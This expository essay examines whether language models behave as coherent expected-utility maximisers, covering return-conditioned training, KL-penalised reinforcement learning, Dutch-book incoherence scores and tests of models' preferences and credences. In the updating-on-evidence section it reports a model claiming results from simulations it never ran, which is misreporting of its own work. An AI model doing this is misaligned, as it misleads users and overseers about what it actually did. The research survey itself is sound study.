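A decision transformer applies conditioning to a whole series of acts. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2021, using the type of neural network on which most language models run. It learns from records of states, acts and rewards, in which each step also carries its return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how the system runs after training:

1. The user sets a target return.
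2. The model receives the target and the history so far, and predicts the next act.
3. The system carries out the act and observes the reward and the new state.
4. It subtracts the reward from the target and goes back to step 2.

Goldstein leaves open whether the argument about language models also applies to decision transformers, because it is unclear what semantic coherence would mean for probabilities of acts.

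*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that even with unlimited data, such a model multiplies each act's original probability by the probability that the act leads to the target return. The original probabilities therefore still affect the choice. A new problem is that the model uses the probability of one particular return, which is not the same as expected return.

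Suppose one act always returns .9, while a gamble returns 1 with probability .1 and otherwise nothing. The records contain both equally often. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model always gambles, because only the gamble returned 1 in the records. Its average return is .1. Asking for .9 would solve the problem in this case, because only the first act returns .9.

In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no target makes the model reliably choose the better act. The only possible returns are 0 and 1. One act pays 1 with probability .9 but makes up only a tenth of the records, and the other pays 1 with probability .1 and makes up the rest. Each act paired with a return of 1 therefore accounts for .09 of all records, so a model with a target of 1 picks each act half the time and averages .5. Always picking the first act would average .9. They prove that the method comes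 close to the best policy if acts have almost no random effects, the target is right, and enough of the recorded runs reached it.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested for this weakness. In their gambling task, one act always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but has an average return of -2.5. When the target is 1, a third of the records that match it come from this gamble, so the model keeps taking it. Paster and colleagues compared a decision transformer with CQL, an existing method that learns each act's expected return, and with their own method, ESPER. The table gives each method's best average score, where the maximum is 1.

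| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | .80 | .61 | .99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | .57 | .70 | .81 |

ESPER sorts the recorded runs into groups so that a run's group reveals as little as possible about its luck. It then replaces each run's return with its group's average and trains a model to predict actions given that average. Runs that took the same gamble therefore get the same label, whether they won or lost. The model still predicts actions that fit a target, but the target is now an estimate of expected value.

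Russo's analysis leads to a similar remedy. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the developer can count each run as a success with probability equal to its return. An act's success rate is then its expected return, as with the random benchmark. Instead, developers often count a run as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. In a simulation with 100 acts, one reliable act had an average return of .9, while the other 99 averaged .5 and varied widely. Moderately high thresholds favoured the reliable act and improved on the faithful labels. Very high thresholds favoured the volatile acts, and the result performed worse than the original policy.

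Other researchers have addressed luck, missing combinations and unresponsive models separately. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) conditions only on what the agent can control, and outperformed ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments, but it could not combine the good parts of different runs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address that problem in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* by resetting the target at every step to the best return recorded from the current state onwards. In their toy example, the recorded runs score 80, 81 and 75. An ordinary return-conditioned model can at best repeat the 81, while theirs can switch to another run's actions partway through and score higher.

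Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that several return-conditioned models hardly responded to the target in a simulated running task. They too got an improvement by adding a separate estimate of each act's value, which they trained a second network to produce. They penalised the main model whenever a higher target led it to a less valuable act. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an extremely high target makes their model pick the act with the highest estimated value.

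### Rewards with a penalty for change

Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities directly, so nobody has to ask for success. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. The aim is then to find a policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

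π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.
2. Substituting this for the reward cancels π₀, and the quantity to maximise becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).
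3. The first term does not depend on π. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π is the same as π*.

Suppose a and b have rewards equal to their success rates, .5 and .9. With β = 1, the weights are .9 × exp(.5) = 1.48 for a and .1 × exp(.9) = .25 for b, so b's probability is .14. With β = .1, b's probability is .86.

Greedy selection from π* picks the output with the highest value of r(y) + β ln π₀(y). This sum includes the reward, but it also favours outputs that were likely under the original model. In the example, b's reward is higher by .4, but a's log-probability is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Greedy selection therefore picks b only if β is below .4/2.2, or about .18.

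If the original model gives every option the same probability, the bonus makes no difference, and each option's probability is proportional to exp(r/β). This is Boltzmann choice, the relative of Luce's rule that Goldstein mentions. A Boltzmann chooser would pick b with probability .60 if β were 1 and .98 if β were .1. It sometimes picks a worse option, but its most likely choice is always the best one, so selecting the most likely output of such a model is the same as choosing by value.

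Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update on evidence. The original model supplies the prior probabilities, and exp(r/β) serves as the likelihood, as though someone had learned that the output was good. They favour this reading because they want a model to keep producing varied and fluent text. Without the penalty, training would make it produce only its highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly. That would be a defect in a writing assistant, but whenever one option was best, an agent that maximises expected value would always choose it.

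The formula describes the ideal result of training, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same distance from the original model.

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) reports an attempt to measure how far trained models fall short of the values they were trained on. A judge compared each answer with one that people had preferred, and scored it 1 for a win, .5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With a separate model as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning averaged .50 on one set of prompts, and a 72-billion-parameter model averaged .59. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that stood in for an ideal maximiser, averaged .71. When the four smaller models acted as their own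 judges, they still scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers higher than their own, by .03 to .12. However, a small model may recognise a better answer without being able to write one, so these gaps partly reflect ability.

### Reading values from probabilities

The first step of the proof shows how to recover an answer's reward from its probabilities before and after training. With β = 1, the trained model still gives a the higher probability, but b's has risen from .10 to .142, while a's has fallen from .90 to .858. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is .352 for b and −.048 for a. These differ by .4, which is exactly the difference between the rewards. The term β ln Z can vary from one prompt to another, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between those answers.

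Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses this relationship to train language models without a separate reward model. The training data are pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Training raises the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Sarangi and Sinha studied a simplified version of such training, combined with imitation of successes. They prove that using these ratios never makes the ideal result worse than the original model, but using the new model's probabilities alone can. For single decisions, the ratios give a better result than the probabilities alone if the original model already ranks the acts correctly, and a worse one if it ranks them in reverse.

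Goldstein is right that a token probability is not an expected value. But the ratio of a trained model's probability to the original model's can measure value on the same kind of scale as a utility. Whose value it measures depends on the training data. Korbak and colleagues note that annotators in two studies agreed with one another about 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Rewards based on such judgements combine the preferences of people who often disagree, so they may not match any one person's utilities.

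### Expected reward and imagined luck

The Bayesian reading belongs to a broader approach called control as inference. This approach introduces an imaginary event, "the agent acted optimally", whose probability rises exponentially with the reward. Conditioning on this event gives the same formula as before if each act has a fixed reward, but it can give a different result if the reward depends on chance.

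Suppose a safe act always has a reward of .6, while a gamble has a reward of 1 or 0 at even odds. The original model gives each act a probability of .5, and β is .1. Reinforcement learning with a penalty depends on the average reward, which is .5 for the gamble, so the ideal policy picks the safe act with probability .73.

Conditioning on optimality averages exp(r/β) instead. The average is exp(6), or about 403, for the safe act, and .5 × exp(10) + .5 × exp(0), or about 11,014, for the gamble. The conditioned model therefore chooses the gamble with probability .96. It treats the gamble as equivalent to a guaranteed reward of .93, because "the agent acted optimally" is strong evidence that the gamble paid off.

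This model can still be coherent. If all acts had equal original probabilities, its most likely act maximises the expected value of exp(r/β), a risk-seeking utility function. But these are not the utilities the developer specified. Russo, drawing on a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine, explains that practical algorithms avoid the problem by holding the probabilities of events in the environment fixed and adjusting only the policy, so the model can't raise an act's score by assuming good luck.

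### Calculating expected value explicitly

A predictor can also supply the inputs to a calculation and leave the choice to a program. In the umbrella example, a language model could estimate the probability of rain and the utility of each outcome, and a program would then choose the act with the higher expected utility. Goldstein imagines a model that produces a utility function alongside its token probabilities and selects outputs by expected value, but objects that actual language models are not built that way. That is true of the models themselves, but a developer can put one inside a system that chooses by expected value.

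The program still gets its probabilities from a predictor, so it has to make them consistent. In Goldstein's forecasting example, the greedy answers are 30% for A and 40% for B. The greedy answer for "neither" is 70%, because two of the three hypotheses, with a combined weight of .6, assign it that probability. The three answers add up to 140%. If the program divides each by 1.4, it gets about 21% for A, 29% for B and 50% for "neither". It can then calculate 50% for "A or B" without querying the model again. These probabilities are coherent, so the casino can no longer guarantee itself a profit. They differ slightly from the weighted averages, which are 21%, 25% and 54%, and in other cases the difference could be large.

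The program must also use the same probabilities and utilities for every choice, for example by storing them. If it queries the model for new ones each time, they may change with the wording or the set of options, and the choices may conflict again.

*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, an online post, sketches a system that predicts value directly. A model learns to predict acts, states and rewards. The model then predicts the total future reward for each available act, and the system takes the act with the highest prediction. CQL, which did well in the gambling task, also chooses by estimated return, but it learns the estimates without a language model.

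A reader's comment on the post describes two ways the predictions can go wrong. In one, an agent always takes a five-dollar bill over a ten-dollar bill, and a model trained on its choices might wrongly predict that taking the ten would bring nothing. The agent would then keep taking the five and never discover the mistake. Having the agent sometimes act at random during training solves this.

The other problem is that an act can be a sign of something it does not cause. A model may learn that people who visit a doctor are less healthy than people who do not, and a program that maximised predicted health would then advise everyone against seeing a doctor. The prediction measures how welcome the news of a visit would be, as Jeffrey's desirability does. To give good advice, the system needs to estimate the effect of a visit on someone whose initial health is the same whether or not they go.

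### Whether the choices can still be circular

Goldstein's example of circular choices between three actions, A, B and C, shows how much of the original predictor remains. Suppose, as in the earlier variation on this example, that B has a somewhat higher expected utility than the other two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the figures are .55 for A, .65 for B and .55 for C. Applying each method separately to each pair gives these probabilities:

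| Method | A over B | B over C | C over A | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | .60 | .60 | .60 | Circular |
| Conditioning on success once | .56 | .64 | .60 | Circular |
| Conditioning three times | .48 | .71 | .60 | B, then C, then A |
| Penalised reward, β = 1 | .58 | .62 | .60 | Circular |
| Penalised reward, β = .1 | .36 | .80 | .60 | B, then C, then A |

Dividing by the original probabilities, using Boltzmann choice, and calculating explicitly all rank B first and treat A and C as equally good. These methods answer Goldstein's claim because they rank options by value alone. The original cycle remains after a single round of conditioning, or with a large penalty. More rounds or a smaller penalty can remove it, but only if the options differ in value. If all three actions were equally good, the original probabilities would stay at .6 after any number of rounds and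 for any β.

A trader could still exploit such a model, but only for small amounts. Suppose the three actions are equally good, the original model would agree to pay for each swap with probability .6, and the reward counts the fee as a loss. Under greedy selection, the trained model pays only if the fee is worth less than β × ln(.6/.4), or about .4β. With β = .1, that limit is about .04 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and it shrinks towards zero as β does.

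## What tests of language models have found

How much money a bookmaker or trader could take from a language model depends on its answers. Researchers have measured this more thoroughly for stated probabilities than for preferences. A few have also tested whether a model's choices fit the probabilities it states.

### Measuring the best Dutch book

By de Finetti's theorem, stated probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar scored a model's incoherence by calculating the most profitable Dutch book against its stated probabilities. They gave the model an unnamed stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, measured in standard deviations: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events, excluding the impossible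 event and the certain one. The model stated a probability for each event in a separate session.

In one case, the model gave a probability of .4000 to a return between −1 and 0, .3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and .8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to .7833. A bookmaker could buy $1 tickets on the two narrower ranges from the model for a total of 78.33 cents and sell the model one on the wider range for 81.67 cents. Whatever the return, the bookmaker collects as much on the tickets as it owes, so it keeps 3.34 cents, or 1.11 cents per ticket.

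With 14 events, a bookmaker can combine bets in many ways. Andrews and Sarkar find the best combination with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity within limits. For each of the four ranges, the bookmaker's profit is

b₁(M₁ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ − p₂) + … + b₁₄(M₁₄ − p₁₄)

Here p is the probability the model stated for an event, and M is 1 if the event occurs when the return falls in that range and 0 otherwise. The stake b is the number of $1 tickets the bookmaker buys, or a negative number if the bookmaker sells. The program chooses the stakes that maximize the lowest of the four profits. Ignoring minus signs, the stakes can add up to at most 1, so the score is the guaranteed profit per dollar of tickets.

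A score of zero means that the probabilities are coherent. Otherwise, they can be made coherent by changing each one by no more than the score, and no smaller limit would work. In the example, changing each of the three by .0111 gives .4111, .3944 and .8056, which add up correctly.

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 combinations of a stock and a date and collected 365,100 answers from 15 models across all their experiments. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest average score, .0021, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar. Its score was at least one cent per dollar in only 6 of the 100 cases. Rounding could account for at most .00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, .199, or about 20 cents per dollar.

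In Goldstein's example, an imaginary casino makes $40 on three $100 tickets, a score of .133. The least coherent real model did worse than the invented model in that example, and GPT-OSS-120B did about 65 times better. The comparison is rough because the example has only three events, and adding events can raise a score but never lower it.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors ranging from .197 to .216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of .91. The 15 models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All three are newer than GPT-OSS-120B, but none was more coherent on this task.

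### Stable answers that do not fit together

A model might be incoherent because its answers vary at random or because they consistently conflict with each other. The second explanation fits GPT-OSS-120B better. Its answers hardly varied when Andrews and Sarkar repeated the questions, and averaging five answers to each question lowered the incoherence score only modestly.

This also makes Goldstein's explanation unlikely for this model. Goldstein's examples assume that a model is uncertain but has semantically coherent token probabilities. If this model's probabilities were coherent, three conflicting forecasts could not all have probabilities above two thirds, just as three choices in a cycle could not, so answers this stable would not conflict.

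The number and strength of the logical connections between events also affected the score. In one comparison, Andrews and Sarkar asked eight questions about two stocks, four about the first stock alone and four about both together. In the "linked" version, the four joint events covered every way the first stock's return could fall in a particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" version, the joint events were spread over different ranges, so their probabilities did not have to add up to any particular value. The score was about .001 higher in the linked version, and about .002 higher in a similar comparison that used one stock on two days.

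Small changes to the prompt had larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar added remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven remarks increased incoherence, in some cases by a factor of ten. The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism and from one in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Mentioning a number could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards it. If an event and its complement have probabilities of .4 and .6, moving each a tenth of the way to .7 gives .43 and .61, which add up to 1.04.

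Useful information did not always help either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but telling it to count the returns itself made them much less coherent. Naming the company or adding a news headline about it also made the forecasts less coherent.

GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent when it answered all 14 questions in one query, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar contrast between separate and shared contexts for three other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers wrote 30 sets of questions about future events, ten for each of three rules:

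- two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability
- the probabilities of a complete list of incompatible possibilities must add up to 1
- an event cannot be more probable than another event that it guarantees

When the models answered the questions in separate chats, their answers broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single dialogue, Gemini broke a rule in 10 per cent of the sets and Gemma in only one of the 30. These models can evidently apply the rules to answers from earlier in the same dialogue, but 30 sets of questions are too few to establish that they always do.

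Andrews describes a related benchmark that Daniel Paleka and colleagues published in 2025. Models forecast logically connected events, such as an event and its negation, or two events and their conjunction. The benchmark measures how much someone could improve the forecasts without knowing what will happen. For example, if a forecaster gives .6 to an event and .6 to its negation, the squared errors add up to .4² + .6² = .52 whether or not the event occurs. Changing both forecasts to .5 reduces the total to .5 in either case. Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistency even in models that reasoned at length before answering, and found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

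### Updating on evidence

An ideally rational agent must also change its credences correctly when it learns something. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests this with two tasks. In the first, a model plays twenty questions to identify an animal, and the paper compares the model's probabilities with those that follow by Bayes' rule from its own judgements about how likely each animal is to fit each answer. In the second, a model uses up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives all the relevant probabilities, so the correct credences can be calculated.

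Models that answered without reasoning did badly at both. By the end, the probability they gave to the right answer was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than under exact updating. Reasoning improved the results considerably. With it, Gemma 4 31B matched exact updating on the protein task and stayed mostly consistent over ten questions about animals.

The researchers then made the protein task harder, so that no formula gives the answer and a numerical simulation is needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run one, and it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. Its earlier failure was therefore due as much to a missing tool as to how it handled probabilities.

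### Preferences

There is less evidence on preferences, and it is harder to interpret. In the earliest result that Andrews reports, from 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to spend on choices about risk, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. They scored its purchases with Afriat's index, on which perfectly consistent choices score 1. GPT-3.5 averaged above .997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But each problem had only two goods, and there were few budgets, so there were few ways for the model's choices to be inconsistent. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which giving a model a specialised role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made its purchases substantially less consistent.

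Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility. This seems to conflict with Goldstein's claim that a model's preferences are guaranteed to be intransitive. According to Andrews, they also found that some of these models had unappealing goals, so greater coherence did not make the models' values better. Also in 2025, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper constructed Dutch books and money pumps that exploit language models' incoherent probabilities and circular preferences, and proposed ways to fix these weaknesses.

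Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately.

| Axiom | What the model chose between | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same two options twice, in reverse order the second time | Choosing differently, or refusing to compare them |
| Transitivity | Every pair from a set of three options | Choosing in a circle |
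| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10 at 21 different odds | Switching more than once as the odds improved |
| Independence | Two options, then the same two with an equal chance of a third mixed into each | Reversing the first choice |

Models across families and sizes followed the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that non-reasoning models often fail to meet even basic requirements of rationality.

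The tests of continuity and independence, however, reveal little about a model's own preferences, because the prompts included an instruction to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and calculates correctly will pass both tests, but it might still make Allais's popular choices without the instruction. The completeness test doesn't measure gaps in preferences, since a model that always picks the first option on the page would fail it.

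Another doubt about what these tests measure is that a model's answer can contradict its written reasoning. When Tak and colleagues offered a model a choice between $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI system cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then chose the $30. The test records only this answer, which is the sensible choice for anyone who wants money.

Tak and colleagues also gave models choices without telling them what to maximise. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B maximised expected money almost exactly, switching from a sure sum to a gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout became larger. With reasoning off, models often responded only weakly to the difference in average payout. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to act as if it were afraid. A model's risk preferences can therefore depend heavily on the role it is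 given, which supports Andrews's suggestion to fix one role for each batch of questions.

Most models also preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mixture. This resembles the pattern in Ellsberg's example, but a probability function could still fit the models' preferences. In the sample prompt, only red wins, so a model that assigned red a slightly lower probability than black in the unknown urn would have a good reason to choose the known urn. If the same model also preferred the known urn when only black wins, that would rule out this explanation.

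The prices models put on ordinary objects are better evidence of exploitable preferences. People usually demand more to sell a mug they own than they would pay to buy it. On average, all the models in this test did the reverse. If a model would sell a mug for $6 but pay $8 for it, a trader could buy it for $6, sell it back for $8 and repeat. The human pattern doesn't create this opportunity, because the trader would have to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to name a "fair" price rather than the highest they could get. The researchers also tried two other stories with Qwen3-4B. Its selling prices were higher when someone wanted to buy a gift it had received than when it wanted to get rid of something it had bought, but both sets of prices were still below its buying prices overall.

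### Whether choices fit stated probabilities

A model could state coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it acts. This is hard to test without knowing the model's utilities, because an unusual choice may reflect unusual values. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found two conditions that do not depend on those utilities.

If a stated probability is a model's real credence, it should reflect all the information the model has that is relevant to its choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a .3 probability of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease mostly in those who have it. Its choices must reflect information that its stated probabilities left out, because if .3 were its real credence for every patient, its choices could not separate the sick patients from the healthy ones.

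The other condition is that choices should move in a consistent direction as the probability rises. With two options, the model should become steadily more likely to choose the one that is better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions if and only if its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent whose credences are the stated probabilities. The agent's choices may be partly random, as in Boltzmann choice, and it may have any utilities that depend only on the act and the patient's condition. Meeting both conditions would not prove that the model had these credences, because a sufficiently skilled deceiver could meet them too.

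One study tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each model stated the probability of the condition in one conversation and, in a separate one, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. There were 200 cases of each kind, and each model answered every question five times.

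All 16 combinations of model and diagnosis failed the first condition. To see how serious the failures were, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's choice together. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, with choices moving in a consistent direction, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it.

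Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. If half of all patients exercise, and the probability of disease is .1 for those who do and .4 for those who don't, the probability for a patient whose habits are unknown must be .25. The language models generally violated this rule by more than a statistical model trained on the real frequencies did. The language models whose choices best matched their stated probabilities did not reliably have the most consistent probabilities, so the two kinds of coherence need to be tested separately.

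#### One credence behind many answers

A model that fails the first condition may still have a stable credence. If the number it states is a slightly inaccurate report of that credence, and its choice depends on the same credence, the choice will contain information that the number left out. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for such errors. They test whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many different questions about that case.

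Smolin and Wilder tested nine models in three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. In each setting, every model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases. One question asked for a numerical probability, two for a rougher judgement of likelihood, and 13 for a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They required the probability of each decision to rise steadily with the hidden number, because a flexible enough formula could otherwise have fitted almost any behaviour.

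The researchers measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. For the most capable models, the predictions were right between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The probability a model stated was also a good guide to its other answers. For the most capable models, using that one answer improved on guessing by over 90 per cent as much as using all the other answers together.

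Some of the decision problems were equivalent but worded differently. A model might be told to act if the probability of an event was above one third, told to treat missing a real case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one if it did not. If p is the probability of the event, the bet is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, so the threshold is again one third. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to act in the other versions. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to acting at the threshold in its instructions.

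Models with these results could still be vulnerable to Dutch books. Putting cases in the right order most of the time is a much weaker requirement than stating probabilities that add up exactly, and even small errors in those probabilities make a Dutch book possible. Smolin and Wilder gave the models the payoffs in many of the decisions, so their results are stronger evidence of stable credences than of stable utilities.

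In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities stated after the same reasoning than from those stated after different reasoning. Two conversations with one model can therefore lead to different credences, even if the model's choices in each conversation fit the credence it formed there.

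#### Overconfident but consistent

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studied choices that depend on a model's estimate of its own ability. The researchers offered Llama, GPT and Claude models contracts to write short programs, in series of nine. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The researchers ran 512 series, using tasks chosen so that success and failure were equally likely.

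All the models were overconfident and remained so after repeated failures, but some learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

Given their inflated estimates, however, the models chose fairly consistently. For each amount of money a model had already won or lost, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold such that it accepted contracts with a higher estimated chance of success and declined the others. The best thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers then used them to calculate each model's utility for money. A model whose estimate is exactly at the threshold t should be indifferent to the contract, so if it currently has w dollars,

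t × U(w + 1) + (1 − t) × U(w − 1) = U(w)

which can be rearranged as

t × [U(w + 1) − U(w)] = (1 − t) × [U(w) − U(w − 1)]

With a threshold of .6, for example, gaining a dollar counts two thirds as much as losing one. On this measure, all the models were risk-averse.

The equation guarantees that utility rises with wealth for any threshold between 0 and 1, because it makes each gain in utility a positive multiple of the one before. Barkan and colleagues count this rise, which they find in every model, as evidence of rationality, but the evidence that the models maximise expected utility is that their decisions follow thresholds. This evidence is weak for a model that accepts almost everything, because a low threshold would predict nearly all its decisions.

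The design also made consistency easier than in the diagnosis study. The model gave its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so the number was already in the context when it decided. The experiment shows that models can act on a probability they have just written down, but they might not act on the same probability in another conversation.

### Training models to be coherent

Several studies suggest that training can reduce incoherence. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, it also became more consistent on Paleka's benchmark, although they had not trained it for consistency. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a program that updates by Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced another kind of inconsistency in models' predictions by penalising it directly.

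Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) against an opponent that bets on their probabilities. Before training, the opponent could guarantee itself a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar by exploiting inconsistencies between the probabilities a model gave in different question formats, or for a claim and its negation. Penalising the models for the opponent's profits during training cut their losses on negations by a factor of about 100.

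But half of these training runs ended with models whose probabilities were uninformative. Coherence alone does not prevent this, because a model that gave every claim and its negation a probability of .5 would never lose money betting on the pair. Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty for probabilities that did not match the facts, which solved the problem without reducing accuracy. The improvement also extended, though not completely, to a way of phrasing negations that the training had not included.

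The 7-billion-parameter models with almost no measurable incoherence were also almost certain of most of their answers. Extreme confidence can make a forecaster coherent without making it better informed. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent, and whose probabilities are therefore perfectly coherent but useless. Anyone who trains a model for coherence also has to measure its accuracy.

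Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their score as a training reward because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They showed that the score works even for events years away by asking GPT-OSS-120B about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead. The model's average scores were between .007 and .008, more than three times its score for next-day returns.

The most recent models in these studies, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, have been tested on only part of what ideal rationality requires. The Claude models stated probabilities about stock returns, giving a single answer to each question. Smolin and Wilder also tested two of the GPT-5.6 models, in experiments where the instructions often supplied the payoffs. The preference studies included none of these models. Andrews and Sarkar varied the grouping of questions and added irrelevant remarks only with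 GPT-OSS-120B, so it is unknown whether the newest models would respond the same way.

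## Whether incoherence rules out beliefs, desires and agency

Someone with circular preferences still has preferences. Goldstein suspects that the incoherence of language models is more fundamental, and that it may be a reason to deny that they have beliefs and desires at all. Whether it is such a reason depends on what beliefs and desires are.

### Beliefs and desires as explanations of behaviour

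Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. In the strictest version, the behaviour must obey all the axioms of decision theory, and the system's credences and utilities are the ones a representation theorem assigns to it. Andrews proposes using such theorems to test whether a model's answers fit some objective. A strict interpretationist would also treat passing this test as proof that the model had beliefs and desires.

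A model with circular preferences would fail, because no utilities fit them. Goldstein points out that more permissive theories of choice don't help. Neither Buchak's theory nor prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, allows circular preferences. But Meacham and Weisberg object that the strict version would also deny credences and utilities to most people, and Goldstein thinks it is probably too strong.

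A more tolerant interpretationist looks for the most natural credences and utilities that approximately fit the behaviour. On this view, a system can have a few circular preferences and still have desires, but the cause of the lapses matters. Goldstein imagines an organism that maximises expected utility in 95 per cent of its decisions and chooses at random in the rest. The best description of this organism is that it maximises expected utility with some noise. Human lapses often come from particular biases instead, but people's tendency to pursue what they want is still part of the explanation of their behaviour.

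Goldstein argues that next-word predictors are different because we can explain all their outputs, coherent or not, by their token probabilities, without mentioning beliefs or desires.

This argument is flawed because one explanation need not exclude another. A complete account of the signals in someone's brain would explain why they took an umbrella, but it would still be true that they took it because they expected rain. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens because developers pretrained it to predict them. This ignores later training and confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

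The token probabilities also need explaining. If a model trained only on human text gives answer A a high probability, the reason is roughly that people tend to write A in such contexts. This explanation doesn't attribute any goal to the model. If developers have since trained the model with rewards, the reason may be that A leads to a better result.

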